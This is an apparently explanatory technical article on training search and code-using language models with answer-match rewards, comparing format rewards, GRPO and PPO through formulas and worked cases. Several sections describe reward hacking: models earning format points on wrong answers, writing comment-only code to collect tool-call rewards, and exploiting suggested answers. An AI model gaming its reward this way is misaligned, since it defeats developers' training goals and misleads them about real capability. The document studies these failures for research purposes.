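# Training tool-using language models without a format reward: what an answer-match reward optimises and what it misses

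## How tool-using language models are trained on whether the final answer matches

A language model only produces text. To let it look something up or run code, a developer has to wrap it in a program that scans its output for tool calls, which are stretches of text in an agreed syntax. The program runs the search or code that each call specifies and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. A model that works this way over several turns is an agent. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast agents with the models of earlier reinforcement learning, whose whole task was to give one response to one prompt. They already count tool use learned through reinforcement learning as a baseline feature of advanced models, and their examples include OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2.

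In this form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the text of high-scoring attempts more probable and the text of low-scoring attempts less probable. A complete attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer, is called a trajectory. For questions with short factual answers, the simplest way to score a trajectory is to compare its final answer with a reference answer. Some developers use only that comparison. Others also reward the model for writing its tags and tool calls correctly, and researchers disagree about whether the extra reward helps.

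### The Search-R1 loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a search agent on the answer comparison alone. It started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models, mostly using the small ones with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 includes base models, which have only been pretrained on large amounts of text, and instruct models, which have been further trained to follow instructions. The search engine retrieved three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The training questions came from the public collections Natural Questions (real Google queries) and HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one document).

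Every attempt starts from the same prompt. Under its instructions the model should reason between a pair of thinking tags whenever new information arrives, write a query between search tags if it lacks some knowledge, and put the final answer between answer tags without elaboration. The wording allows as many searches as the model likes, although the program in fact stops after four actions by default. The program then runs this loop:

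1. The model generates text, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), until it closes a search tag, closes an answer tag or emits the marker that ends its output.
2. If the new text contains a query between search tags, the program extracts the query, runs the search and appends the passages between a pair of information tags.
3. If the new text contains an answer between answer tags, the trajectory ends there.
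4. If it contains neither, the program appends the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model continues from them.
5. Each pass counts as one action. When the budget runs out the trajectory ends, with or without an answer.

The retry message in step 4 is needed because the program doesn't recognise a query with a missing tag, so it runs no search and returns no passages. The message is worded as a first-person remark, and the model continues from it as it would from its own reasoning. No points are deducted for the mistake, but it uses up one of the attempt's four actions. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a similar agent under a harsher rule, where a malformed tool call immediately ends the attempt with a reward of zero.

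In one of the trajectories that Jin and colleagues print, the task is to name the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A comparison model, which they had trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model searched for the fragrance and got a passage naming Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and got a passage that gave McComb, Mississippi. It already had everything it needed, but it ran a third search, for the location of McComb, before answering "McComb, Mississippi". The researchers interpret the third search as self-verification, which may give the model too much credit. The three searches and the answer used the full budget of four steps, so if the model had searched again instead of answering, the trajectory would have ended with no answer to score.

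In a trajectory like this, the model writes the reasoning, the queries and the answer, and the search engine supplies the passages. Training adjusts the probability of each token, so without some precaution it would also push the model towards reproducing Wikipedia sentences that appeared in a successful attempt. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text from the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that only tokens the model generated enter the calculation. The passages remain in the model's context, so they still influence what it writes next. The mask raised the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 0.343 to 0.431 for the 7-billion-parameter base model, and from 0.262 to 0.303 for the 3-billion-parameter base model.

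### How a program scores an answer

Search-R1 uses an outcome reward, which gives each trajectory one score based only on its final answer. To compute the score, a program takes the text between the answer tags, a step called answer extraction, and compares it with the stored answer. A reward computed this way is an answer-match reward.

Search-R1 uses exact match (EM), which gives 1 if the two texts are identical after normalisation and 0 otherwise. Normalisation removes differences that do not affect whether an answer is right. The reading-comprehension dataset *SQuAD* (2016) ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", while Wan and colleagues convert everything to lower case and remove punctuation. If a question has several stored answers, matching any of them is enough. For example, "mccomb mississippi" scores 1 against the stored "McComb, Mississippi", but "McComb" on its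 own scores 0.

An F1 reward gives partial credit for shared words. Let $G$ be the set of words in the model's answer, $T$ the set of words in the stored answer, and $C$ the words they have in common. Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the stored answer, $P = |C|/|G|$. Recall is the share of the stored answer's words that the model produced, $R = |C|/|T|$. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

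$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" has precision 1 and recall 1/2, which gives an F1 of 2/3. "McComb, Mississippi, United States" has precision 1/2 and recall 1, so its F1 is also 2/3, although exact match would score it 0. "Houston" scores 0 on both F1 and exact match.

*SQuAD* used exact match (EM) and F1 to grade finished systems. Developers of search agents have since used both as training rewards, and Wan and colleagues describe F1 as the more common choice. They think EM is too strict about wording and F1 can give a high reward to wrong answers that share words with the right one.

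Training can add two other kinds of reward to the answer score, though Search-R1 uses neither. A process reward scores intermediate steps. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the Search-R1 researchers, tested one that adds a bonus when the retrieved passages contain the stored answer, even if the model then gets the question wrong. A format reward is a separate reward for following the prescribed output structure, or a penalty for breaking it, whatever the answer.

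Training on exact match alone produced a working search agent at this scale. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431 on the benchmarks, against 0.304 for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size that received retrieved passages with the question and did no searching of its own. The same base model scored 0.276 after reinforcement learning without a search engine. The instruct models started with a higher reward and learned faster, but the base models earned very similar rewards by the end of training. On the benchmarks, the base model scored higher at 7 billion parameters (0.431 to 0.385), and the instruct model scored higher at 3 billion (0.325 to 0.303).

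### From a score to a change in the model

Training algorithms reinforce a trajectory according to its advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than a baseline. The raw score is a poor guide because a correct answer scores 1 even if the model always gets that question right and so has made no progress. A positive advantage makes the trajectory's tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less probable, with the size of the advantage setting the size of the change. Search-R1 used two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, which differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline.

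PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns its baseline by training a second network, the value model, alongside the language model. The value model is typically the same size as the language model and predicts the reward from any point in a trajectory. With the settings in Search-R1, and ignoring the KL penalty described below, a token's advantage is the final score minus the prediction at that token. If the prediction has risen to 0.9 by the time the passage with the birthplace arrives, the tokens after it get little credit for the correct answer, because the prediction was already close to the final score.

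PPO also limits how far one update can move the model, using a clipping rule introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). For each token, the rule uses the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated the attempt, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band. In Search-R1 the band ran from 0.8 to 1.2.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of attempts at the same question and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. This saves a good deal of memory: *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, counts two sets of model weights where PPO needs three. If the attempts at a question earn rewards with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and attempt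 $i$ earns $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on tool use in mathematics, still uses the formula in this form.

Search-R1 sampled five attempts per question when trained with GRPO. If one of the five is correct under exact match, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4 (dividing by five; some implementations divide by four), so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If four of the five are correct, each correct attempt gets only +0.5 and the single failure gets −2. The rarer outcome in a group therefore has the larger effect per attempt.

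If all five attempts at a question score the same, whether all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. Wan and colleagues found that this happened with a considerable fraction of their training questions. They sampled 256 attempts at each question and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in 2.5% to 50% of attempts for their easier collection, and in 2.5% to 10% for their harder one.

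Under an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. In the Curious trajectory, it would reinforce the unnecessary third search as strongly as the second, which found the answer. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it, so credit can differ between steps. In the Search-R1 experiments, GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed after many training steps while PPO stayed stable. Jin and colleagues made PPO their default.

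The last component is an optional KL penalty, which discourages large changes in the model's output probabilities. KL divergence measures how far these probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a fixed earlier version of the same model. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Search-R1 used a much weaker 0.001 and also masked the retrieved text when computing the penalty. Wan and colleagues and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* both omit the KL penalty.

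### Where the format reward came from

The choice between scoring the answer alone and scoring the format too goes back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model without tools that DeepSeek presented in January 2025. DeepSeek trained a large base model with GRPO on mathematics, coding and logic problems, with 16 attempts per question, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Search-R1 explicitly extends the same recipe to search.

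R1-Zero had a format reward, although the introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward signal "solely based on the correctness of final predictions". The formula in the paper's section on reward design adds two parts with equal weight: an accuracy reward, for a correct answer or for code that passes its tests, and a format reward, for putting the reasoning between thinking tags. DeepSeek wanted the tags so that people could tell the reasoning apart from the answer and analyse it afterwards. Tags serve a different purpose in a search agent, where a missing tag means that no search takes place.

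DeepSeek deliberately avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models exploit such judges through reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model scores well in ways that defeat the reward's purpose, for instance by picking up a style that the judge overrates. Rules that check an answer against a stored one leave less room for this. DeepSeek did use learned judges for general helpfulness in the later DeepSeek-R1 model, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in one training stage, to limit reward hacking.

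Several successors then dropped the format reward. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, cites work by Hu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues that used only accuracy rewards. Jin and colleagues left the format reward out of Search-R1, explaining that their trained model already followed the required structure. Other developers kept it. The search agent in *DeepResearcher* (2025) receives −1 for any format error and its F1 score otherwise. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, grades format on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.5 for proper answer tags, 0.2 each for inline citations and reasoning blocks, and 0.1 for at least one valid tool call.

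These designs give different rewards to the same trajectory. The table compares Search-R1's reward with three that include format. The last row uses the formula from the follow-up study by Jin and colleagues, with the format weight set to 0.2, as they did for the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero row assumes that each of the reward's two parts is worth one point.

| Reward design | Right answer, correct format | Right answer, faulty format | Wrong answer, correct format | Wrong answer, faulty format |
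|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1 | 1, if the program can still extract the answer | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepResearcher | 1 | −1 | F1 score, 0 if no words match | −1 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Search-R1 gives a correct answer the full reward even if its format is faulty, whereas DeepResearcher gives it the lowest possible score. Search-R1 gives every wrong answer zero reward regardless of format, so when all attempts at a question are wrong, the model gets no signal about format from that question.

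## What is optimised when only the answer is scored

Training without a format reward still puts some pressure on format, because the scoring program can only compare an answer that it can find. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics and reasoning problems, without tools or a format reward. Its scoring program took the text between the answer tags and gave 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. An attempt that states the right number without the tags gets 0.

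The expected reward on a question is therefore a product:

$$E[r] = P(\text{extractable}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{extractable})$$

Suppose a model tags its answer in 40% of attempts, and 30% of the tagged answers are right. Its expected reward is 0.12. If it learned to tag every answer and nothing else changed, its expected reward would rise to 0.30, although it would be no better at answering the questions. Training tends to produce this gain because only tagged attempts can score above 0. Hu and colleagues report that their base models produced well-formed responses with high probability from the start, and that the share of these responses rose quickly early in training. Their prompt made this easier by repeating the instruction to use answer tags and by ending with an opening thinking tag, so the model never had to write that tag.

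The pressure to use the tags grows with the model's accuracy. At 30% accuracy, a missing answer tag lowers the reward by 0.3 points on average. At 2% accuracy, it lowers the reward by only 0.02, so a model that gets most questions wrong learns very little about tagging its answers from this reward. The pressure also applies only to tags the program reads. Search-R1's program reads the search and answer tags, but never checks for the thinking tags that the prompt also specifies.

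*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It tracked internal features during training on mathematics and found that training mainly made a few formatting tokens more frequent, such as step breaks and answer delimiters. Answer extraction could explain the increase in delimiters, but something else must have made step breaks more common, because an extraction program doesn't use them.

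### Search tags count only through the answer

A malformed search call costs nothing in itself under an answer-match reward. It matters if the model needed the passages. For a given question, let $s$ be the probability that the model makes a working search, $a_1$ its chance of a match when it does, and $a_0$ its chance when it doesn't. Then

$$E[r] = a_0 + s\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

and the pressure to search, and so to write search tags correctly, is the difference $a_1 - a_0$. If the model already knows the answer, the difference is close to zero. If searching does harm, by using up actions or filling the context with irrelevant text, the difference is negative and training pushes the model away from searching.

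Jin and colleagues tested something close to this in their follow-up to Search-R1, where they trained the 7-billion-parameter base model with search engines of different quality. When the engine returned random passages, the agent quickly learned to avoid it and ended with an average exact match of 0.241. With BM25, an older method that ranks passages by shared keywords, the agent searched more and more as training went on and reached 0.352. With the strongest engine, it searched a moderate number of times and reached 0.430. Avoiding search was the right behaviour for the agent trained on random passages, but that agent would tend not to use a good search engine if deployed with one.

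### One group, token by token

GRPO applies these average pressures one group at a time, and a single group can push the model in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, one correct attempt in a group of five gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the general form. If $m$ of $K$ attempts succeed, each success gets $\sqrt{(K-m)/m}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{m/(K-m)}$, using the population standard deviation (dividing by $K$).

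Suppose that in the correct attempt, the model left the closing tag off its first query, received the retry message, searched again properly and answered. In the other four attempts, it wrote a well-formed query the first time but gave a wrong answer. Every token the model wrote in the correct attempt gets +2, including the malformed query, while every token of the four well-formed queries gets −0.5.

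*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives an update rule for a simplified model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Under this rule, because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the net push on an action is proportional to the sum of the advantages of the attempts that chose it. That sum is +2 for the malformed query and 4 × −0.5 = −2 for the well-formed one. If all five attempts had opened with the same query, well-formed or not, the sum would have been zero.

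A real language model only approximates this. Its attempts soon diverge, so later choices arise in different contexts. Search-R1's version of GRPO also averages over the tokens in each attempt, which gives a tag in a long attempt less weight than the same tag in a short one. A firmly established format is still fairly safe, because when nearly every attempt uses the correct tags, the updates that raise and lower the probability of those tags nearly cancel, whatever the answers were.

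Over many groups, accidents like the malformed query should average out, and what remains is any consistent link between a habit and success. Soubki and colleagues express this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let $s$ now measure some property of an output, such as whether it contains a malformed call, and let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the model's outputs. Let $\omega$ be an output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Then

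$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A habit becomes more common when outputs that show it gain probability, on average, relative to the rest, even if the reward doesn't score the habit directly. Without a format reward, malformed calls that make failure more likely should decline, while those that don't affect success show no consistent trend. The equation is exact for properties of the text itself, but it only accounts for the change between two checkpoints and, as the researchers acknowledge, can't forecast a whole training run.

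### A format reward as a second term

The format reward in the follow-up study by Jin and colleagues has four cases, which reduce to one line. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $f$ be 1 if the whole trajectory is well-formed and 0 if not. Then

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda f$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ this gives the rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 in the earlier table. The expected reward is $(1-\lambda)P(\text{correct}) + \lambda P(\text{well-formed})$. Good format now adds $\lambda$ to the reward however inaccurate the model is, whereas under extraction alone it is worth less when the model is less accurate.

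The weight $\lambda$ also determines how much correct formatting counts relative to a correct answer. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a malformed right answer and a well-formed wrong one receive the same reward. Jin and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6 and 0.8, a well-formed wrong answer received more reward than a malformed right one. They chose 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Their published checking code is much stricter than answer extraction. It requires equal numbers of opening and closing tags, a thinking block before every search and before the answer, and no stray text between blocks. A retry message between blocks counts as stray text, so one malformed call can forfeit the format reward for the entire trajectory. But the code doesn't check what the blocks contain, so an empty thinking block followed by a wrong answer passes, even with no search.

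The next table shows a group of five under both rewards, with $\lambda = 0.2$. With the format reward, the mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is about 0.37.

| Attempts | Reward, answer only | Advantage, answer only | Reward with format | Advantage with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right and well-formed | 1 | +2.00 | 1 | +1.94 |
| Two wrong and well-formed | 0 | −0.50 | 0.2 | −0.22 |
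| Two wrong and malformed | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.75 |

The advantages of the three well-formed attempts add up to +1 with the answer-only reward and about +1.5 with the format reward. Both rewards reinforce the format, because the successful attempt happened to be well-formed. With the format reward, the two well-formed failures still get negative advantages, but less negative than those of the malformed ones.

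If the correct attempt is malformed instead and the other four are unchanged, the answer-only reward gives the well-formed attempts a total of −1. A format weight of 0.2 raises the total to about −0.3, which in this group isn't enough to offset one lucky malformed success. A weight of 0.4 raises it to +1.

When every answer in a group is wrong, however, only format can vary, and the weight of the format reward has no effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two attempts are well-formed and three are malformed. With a weight of 0.2, their rewards are 0.2 and 0, and their advantages are about +1.22 and −0.82. A weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages.

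Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA studied this property of GRPO in *GDPO*. With two attempts per group and two rewards worth one point each, a group with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2, even though the better attempt in the second group met both goals. They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call tools, with a format reward from 0 to 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Their own method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, correctness improved as much as with GDPO, but the format reward failed to converge. This would be expected if the division had been enlarging small differences in format, though they didn't test that explanation directly.

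### Questions that give no signal

With only the answer scored, hard questions often produce groups in which every attempt fails, and such groups carry no signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ contains at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

For $p = 0.02$ and $G = 5$, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, so roughly nine groups in ten give no training signal. A group of 64 would contain a success about 73% of the time, but would use much more compute per question. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (Qiao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of a mixed group, with both successes and failures, as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the same reasoning to select questions of medium difficulty. For success rates between 20% and 80%, it puts the expected share of mixed groups at 83.2% or more, which corresponds to groups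 of eight. At a success rate of 10%, the formula gives about 57% for the same group size.

Bad formatting can make an easy question look hard. If a model gets 20% of its readable answers right but produces a readable answer in only 10% of attempts, its success rate is 0.02. About 90% of its groups of five attempts then provide no training signal, because every attempt fails. With perfect formatting, two-thirds of the groups would contain both successes and failures. Under an answer-only reward, the model can learn the format only from successes, which already require the format. With a format reward, about 41% of this model's groups would provide a signal because they contain both readable and unreadable attempts, so the model could learn to format its answers before it learned to get them right.

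*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a silent group in which a model with a code interpreter failed all eight attempts at one problem. Four attempts used up their 8,192 tokens without calling the interpreter, and a fifth was cut off after one failed call. The other three used the interpreter up to the eight-turn limit and settled on a program with a logic error. A reader would say that these three came closer, but GRPO gives all eight attempts an advantage of zero.

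More elaborate rewards don't necessarily help in such cases. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a path-finding task that it initially never solved, on a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes. Ordinary training on the outcome failed, as did two methods that score intermediate steps and one that encourages varied attempts. Each step's score depended on how often attempts continued from that step succeeded, so with no successes the step scores were also zero. Mixing in easier graphs with five branches of five nodes worked, but graphs with only two branches taught the model to explore two branches and stop.

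In a related experiment, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes a model needs to learn a behaviour. The researchers trained tiny language models from scratch, mostly with about 11 million parameters, on a puzzle in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. They then trained the models on outcomes alone. The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. About 10 such groups gave a one-in-ten chance of learning, 35 gave even odds and 80 gave a nine-in-ten chance.

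When switching was too rare, training cut its already small probability by between a quarter and a half. The familiar tool usually worked, so training kept reinforcing it. A search agent can get into the same position if it often answers correctly from memory and rarely produces a working search call. Jin and colleagues saw signs of this in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had specialised for reasoning. It struggled to start making search calls, which they attribute to its weak grasp of the required format. The threshold of 35 shouldn't be applied to such models, because it changed with learning rate and model size even among the tiny models, but the logic of counting successful groups is more likely to transfer.

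A rare success also has an outsized influence. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage of a correct attempt grow without limit as the success rate falls. One success in a group of 64 gets an advantage of about +7.9, against +2 in a group of five. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyses the resulting noise, which arises because a lone success has no others to average out its accidental features. If the one success in a group of 64 contains a malformed call, that call also receives the full +7.9.

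### What affects the score and what does not

The table below sorts some common behaviours of a search agent by their effect on the reward. In the first results column, the reward is exact match on the answer alone, with Search-R1's loop and its limit of four actions. The second adds the format reward with weight $\lambda$.

| Behaviour | Answer only | With the format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer between answer tags | Earns 1 | Earns 1 if all else is well-formed |
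| No readable answer | Earns 0 | Earns 0 |
| Wrong answer between answer tags | Earns 0 | Earns λ if all else is well-formed |
| Extra words around a correct answer | Earns 0 | Earns λ if all else is well-formed |
| Search that finds a needed fact | Raises the chance of a match | Raises the chance of a match |
| Malformed call followed by recovery | Uses one action, otherwise no effect | Usually also forfeits λ |
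| Missing thinking tags | No direct effect | Forfeits λ |
| Unnecessary search | No effect unless the actions run out | No effect unless the actions run out |
| Correct answer from memory or a guess | Earns 1 | Earns 1 if all else is well-formed |

No reward in the answer-only column is negative. A failed attempt gets a negative advantage only when other attempts at the same question did better, so the model can be penalised for leaving out an answer on one question and not on the next. The format reward changes several rows, but it does not discourage pointless searches or lucky guesses in well-formed output.

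### Exploits, blind spots and collapses

Bad behaviour in a model trained this way can have three causes. The first is reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the reward. With the format reward above, a model could settle for well-formed wrong answers on hard questions and receive $\lambda$ each time. The measured reward rises, so the training curve looks good. More training makes the problem worse, and the remedy is to change the reward or the way the program checks it.

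A behaviour is in a blind spot when it doesn't affect the reward. Thinking tags are an example under Search-R1's reward, so they may stay, disappear or change during training. They can change by chance, as when a rare success happens to lack them. They can also change through correlation, if attempts that omit the tags tend to be right for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call the effect of such a correlation trait hitchhiking. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, they gave some actions a trait that had no effect on the reward. Training on the reward alone made the trait spread when it was more common among good actions and decline when it was more common among bad ones.

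Their experiment with a language model is harder to classify. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model learned to follow almost all of them, including wrong ones in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no influence by the end of training. The researchers call this hitchhiking rather than reward hacking. But with four options, a random guess is right only 25% of the time, so following suggestions that were right half the time directly raised the reward of a model that was poor at arithmetic. That looks closer to an exploited shortcut than to a trait carried along by correlation. The distinction depends on whether the behaviour itself causes the extra reward, and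 a training log alone isn't enough to determine that.

A collapse lowers the measured reward, so it can't be reward hacking, and the fault may lie in the updates rather than the reward. Search-R1's collapses under GRPO are of this kind. Jin and colleagues found that larger groups learned faster but were more likely to collapse, and that a group size of one gave the best benchmark average, 0.410 against 0.350 for groups of five. With no other attempts to compare against, GRPO reduces to REINFORCE, an older algorithm that in its plain form weights each attempt by its own reward. Failed attempts then have a weight of zero, so training never suppresses the correct tags in them. That may partly explain the stability, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Prakash and Buvanesh give some support to the idea that suppression is dangerous. In one of the methods they tested, outputs degenerated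 into repeated characters, which they attribute to very large negative updates.

A formatting error that the reward doesn't detect can also lead to a collapse in performance. Suppose the model gradually stops closing its search tags while training on questions it can answer from memory. The reward doesn't change, and only a weak KL penalty discourages the drift. When the model then reaches questions that require a search, its calls fail and its success rate drops. More of its groups provide no learning signal, and the successes that could have restored the tags become rarer. A developer who tracked only the reward would not notice the problem until this last stage, whereas a count of malformed calls would show it from the start.

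## The case for leaving the format reward out

Developers who reward only the answer still need the model to follow the format, but they argue that it learns to do so anyway, because an attempt with no readable answer can't score. They also object that a model can collect a separate format reward without solving anything, and that a strict format rule penalises attempts that reach the right answer but present it wrongly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* makes this case cautiously, saying that explicit format rewards may be unnecessary in some cases and may encourage reward hacking.

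### Learning the format from the answer reward

Hu and colleagues go further in Open-Reasoner-Zero, calling a minimal reward "not only sufficient but optimal" for training base models to reason. They present a graph as evidence that a base model quickly learns to use the tags, but give no percentages in the text. They also mention preliminary experiments with more complicated rewards, but don't report the results.

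Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, 92.2% on MATH500 (a set of competition problems) and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). DeepSeek's own R1-Zero-style model, built on the same Qwen2.5 base, scored 47.0%, 91.6% and 55.0%, and took ten times as many training steps. So a model can reach these scores without a format reward. But this comparison doesn't show whether leaving it out helped, because the two projects also differed in their algorithm, training data and use of a KL penalty.

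The conditions were also favourable because Hu and colleagues removed problems with a pass rate of zero before training and sampled 64 attempts at each question. Both choices make it more likely that some attempt succeeds and that its tags are reinforced.

Jin and colleagues make the same argument for an agent with a search engine. They left the format reward out of Search-R1 because their "learned model already demonstrates strong structural adherence", and they left more complex format rewards to future work. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431, a relative gain of 41% over plain retrieval. The 3-billion-parameter instruct model scored 0.325 against 0.270 for retrieval, a gain of 20%. The 3-billion-parameter base model did less well, and it barely beat retrieval on two sets of multi-step questions (0.049 to 0.047 on Musique, and 0.088 to 0.080 on Bamboogle). We can't tell from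 the scores alone whether malformed calls contributed to its weaker results.

Jin and colleagues' reason for omitting the format reward describes the model after training, and they give no figure for it. But other details in their paper support it. They used instruct models for the prompting-only comparisons because base models failed to follow instructions. Yet the 7-billion-parameter base model made more and more valid search calls during training. Its responses became much shorter in the first 100 steps as it dropped filler words, then grew again as it searched more. This is decent evidence that a model can learn a tool format from the answer reward. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains a search agent using a language model in place of a search engine, also omits the format reward, on the grounds that the outputs were consistently well-formed.

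Much of this evidence comes from Qwen2.5, which may be an unusually easy case. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, argue that the Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions well because their pretraining included a lot of synthetic data. They trained ten base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. All ten improved. Llama-3.1-8B's average across six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 5.3% to 18.6%.

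The approach also works outside the Qwen family, though with simpler prompts. Zeng and colleagues used these for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models, because complex prompts often made training unstable in models that followed instructions poorly. These models probably succeeded partly because the simpler prompts gave them fewer instructions to follow. Mistral-7B also produced incoherent text in a mixture of languages, and many of its outputs reached the length limit, but its accuracy, which was all the reward measured, still rose.

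Zhang, Gao and colleagues (*STVG-R1*, 2026) compared training with and without a format reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes video as well as text, to find when an event happens in a video and which numbered object it involves. Their reward has three parts, each worth up to one point: overlap with the correct time span, the correct object, and the presence of thinking and answer tags (the format reward). Removing the format reward left the training curves nearly identical. They attribute this to the model's existing ability to use the tags.

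With a model like that, GRPO almost inevitably produces this result. If all eight attempts at a question earn the format point, the group's mean rises by 1, its standard deviation stays the same and every advantage is unchanged. The experiment therefore confirms that a format reward is redundant when the model already follows the format, but it can't show what happens to a model that often leaves the tags out. Zhang and colleagues still kept the format reward in their final design.

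### Collecting the reward without the answer

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model that earned format points while failing the problems, because those points didn't depend on getting the answer right. The guide's proposed fix is to award format points only when the answer is correct.

Rewards for using tools have the same weakness. *CodeDance* (2025) trains a model to write code when reasoning about images. When the reward reinforced every successful tool call, the model sometimes wrote code that contained only comments, which runs without error but does nothing. *ReTool* (2025), which trains a model to use a code interpreter, rewards only the accuracy of the answer. It omits a reward for code that executes, in the hope of reducing reward hacking and encouraging more varied ways of solving problems.

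Once the model earns a format bonus on every attempt, though, the bonus cancels out of the GRPO advantages, as in the video experiment, and the model learns only from differences in the answers. The bonus can do lasting harm only if following the format conflicts with solving the problem. For example, a long attempt might risk breaking a format rule that a short guess would satisfy.

### Punishing right answers

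The argument against strict format rules rests mainly on an experiment by Zeng and colleagues. They compared their correctness-only reward with one that gives −1 to any response that breaks the required format, such as by not putting the final answer in a LaTeX box. Under the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well at first, but later in training it lost accuracy and its reasoning became much shorter.

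A short calculation shows why the penalty is so hard on a weak model. Let $f$ be the probability that a response is well-formed and $a$ the probability that a well-formed response is correct. The expected reward is

$$E[r] = fa - (1-f) = f(1+a) - 1$$

Suppose a model boxes a share $f$ of its answers, and a share $a$ of those are right. When format is also rewarded, a small improvement in format raises the expected reward at a rate of $1+a$, and a small improvement in accuracy raises it at a rate of $f$. If $f$ and $a$ are both 10%, the rates are 1.1 and 0.1, so improving format raises the reward eleven times as much as an equal improvement in accuracy. This fits the researchers' report that Llama-3.1-8B optimised for the format and never learned to answer correctly.

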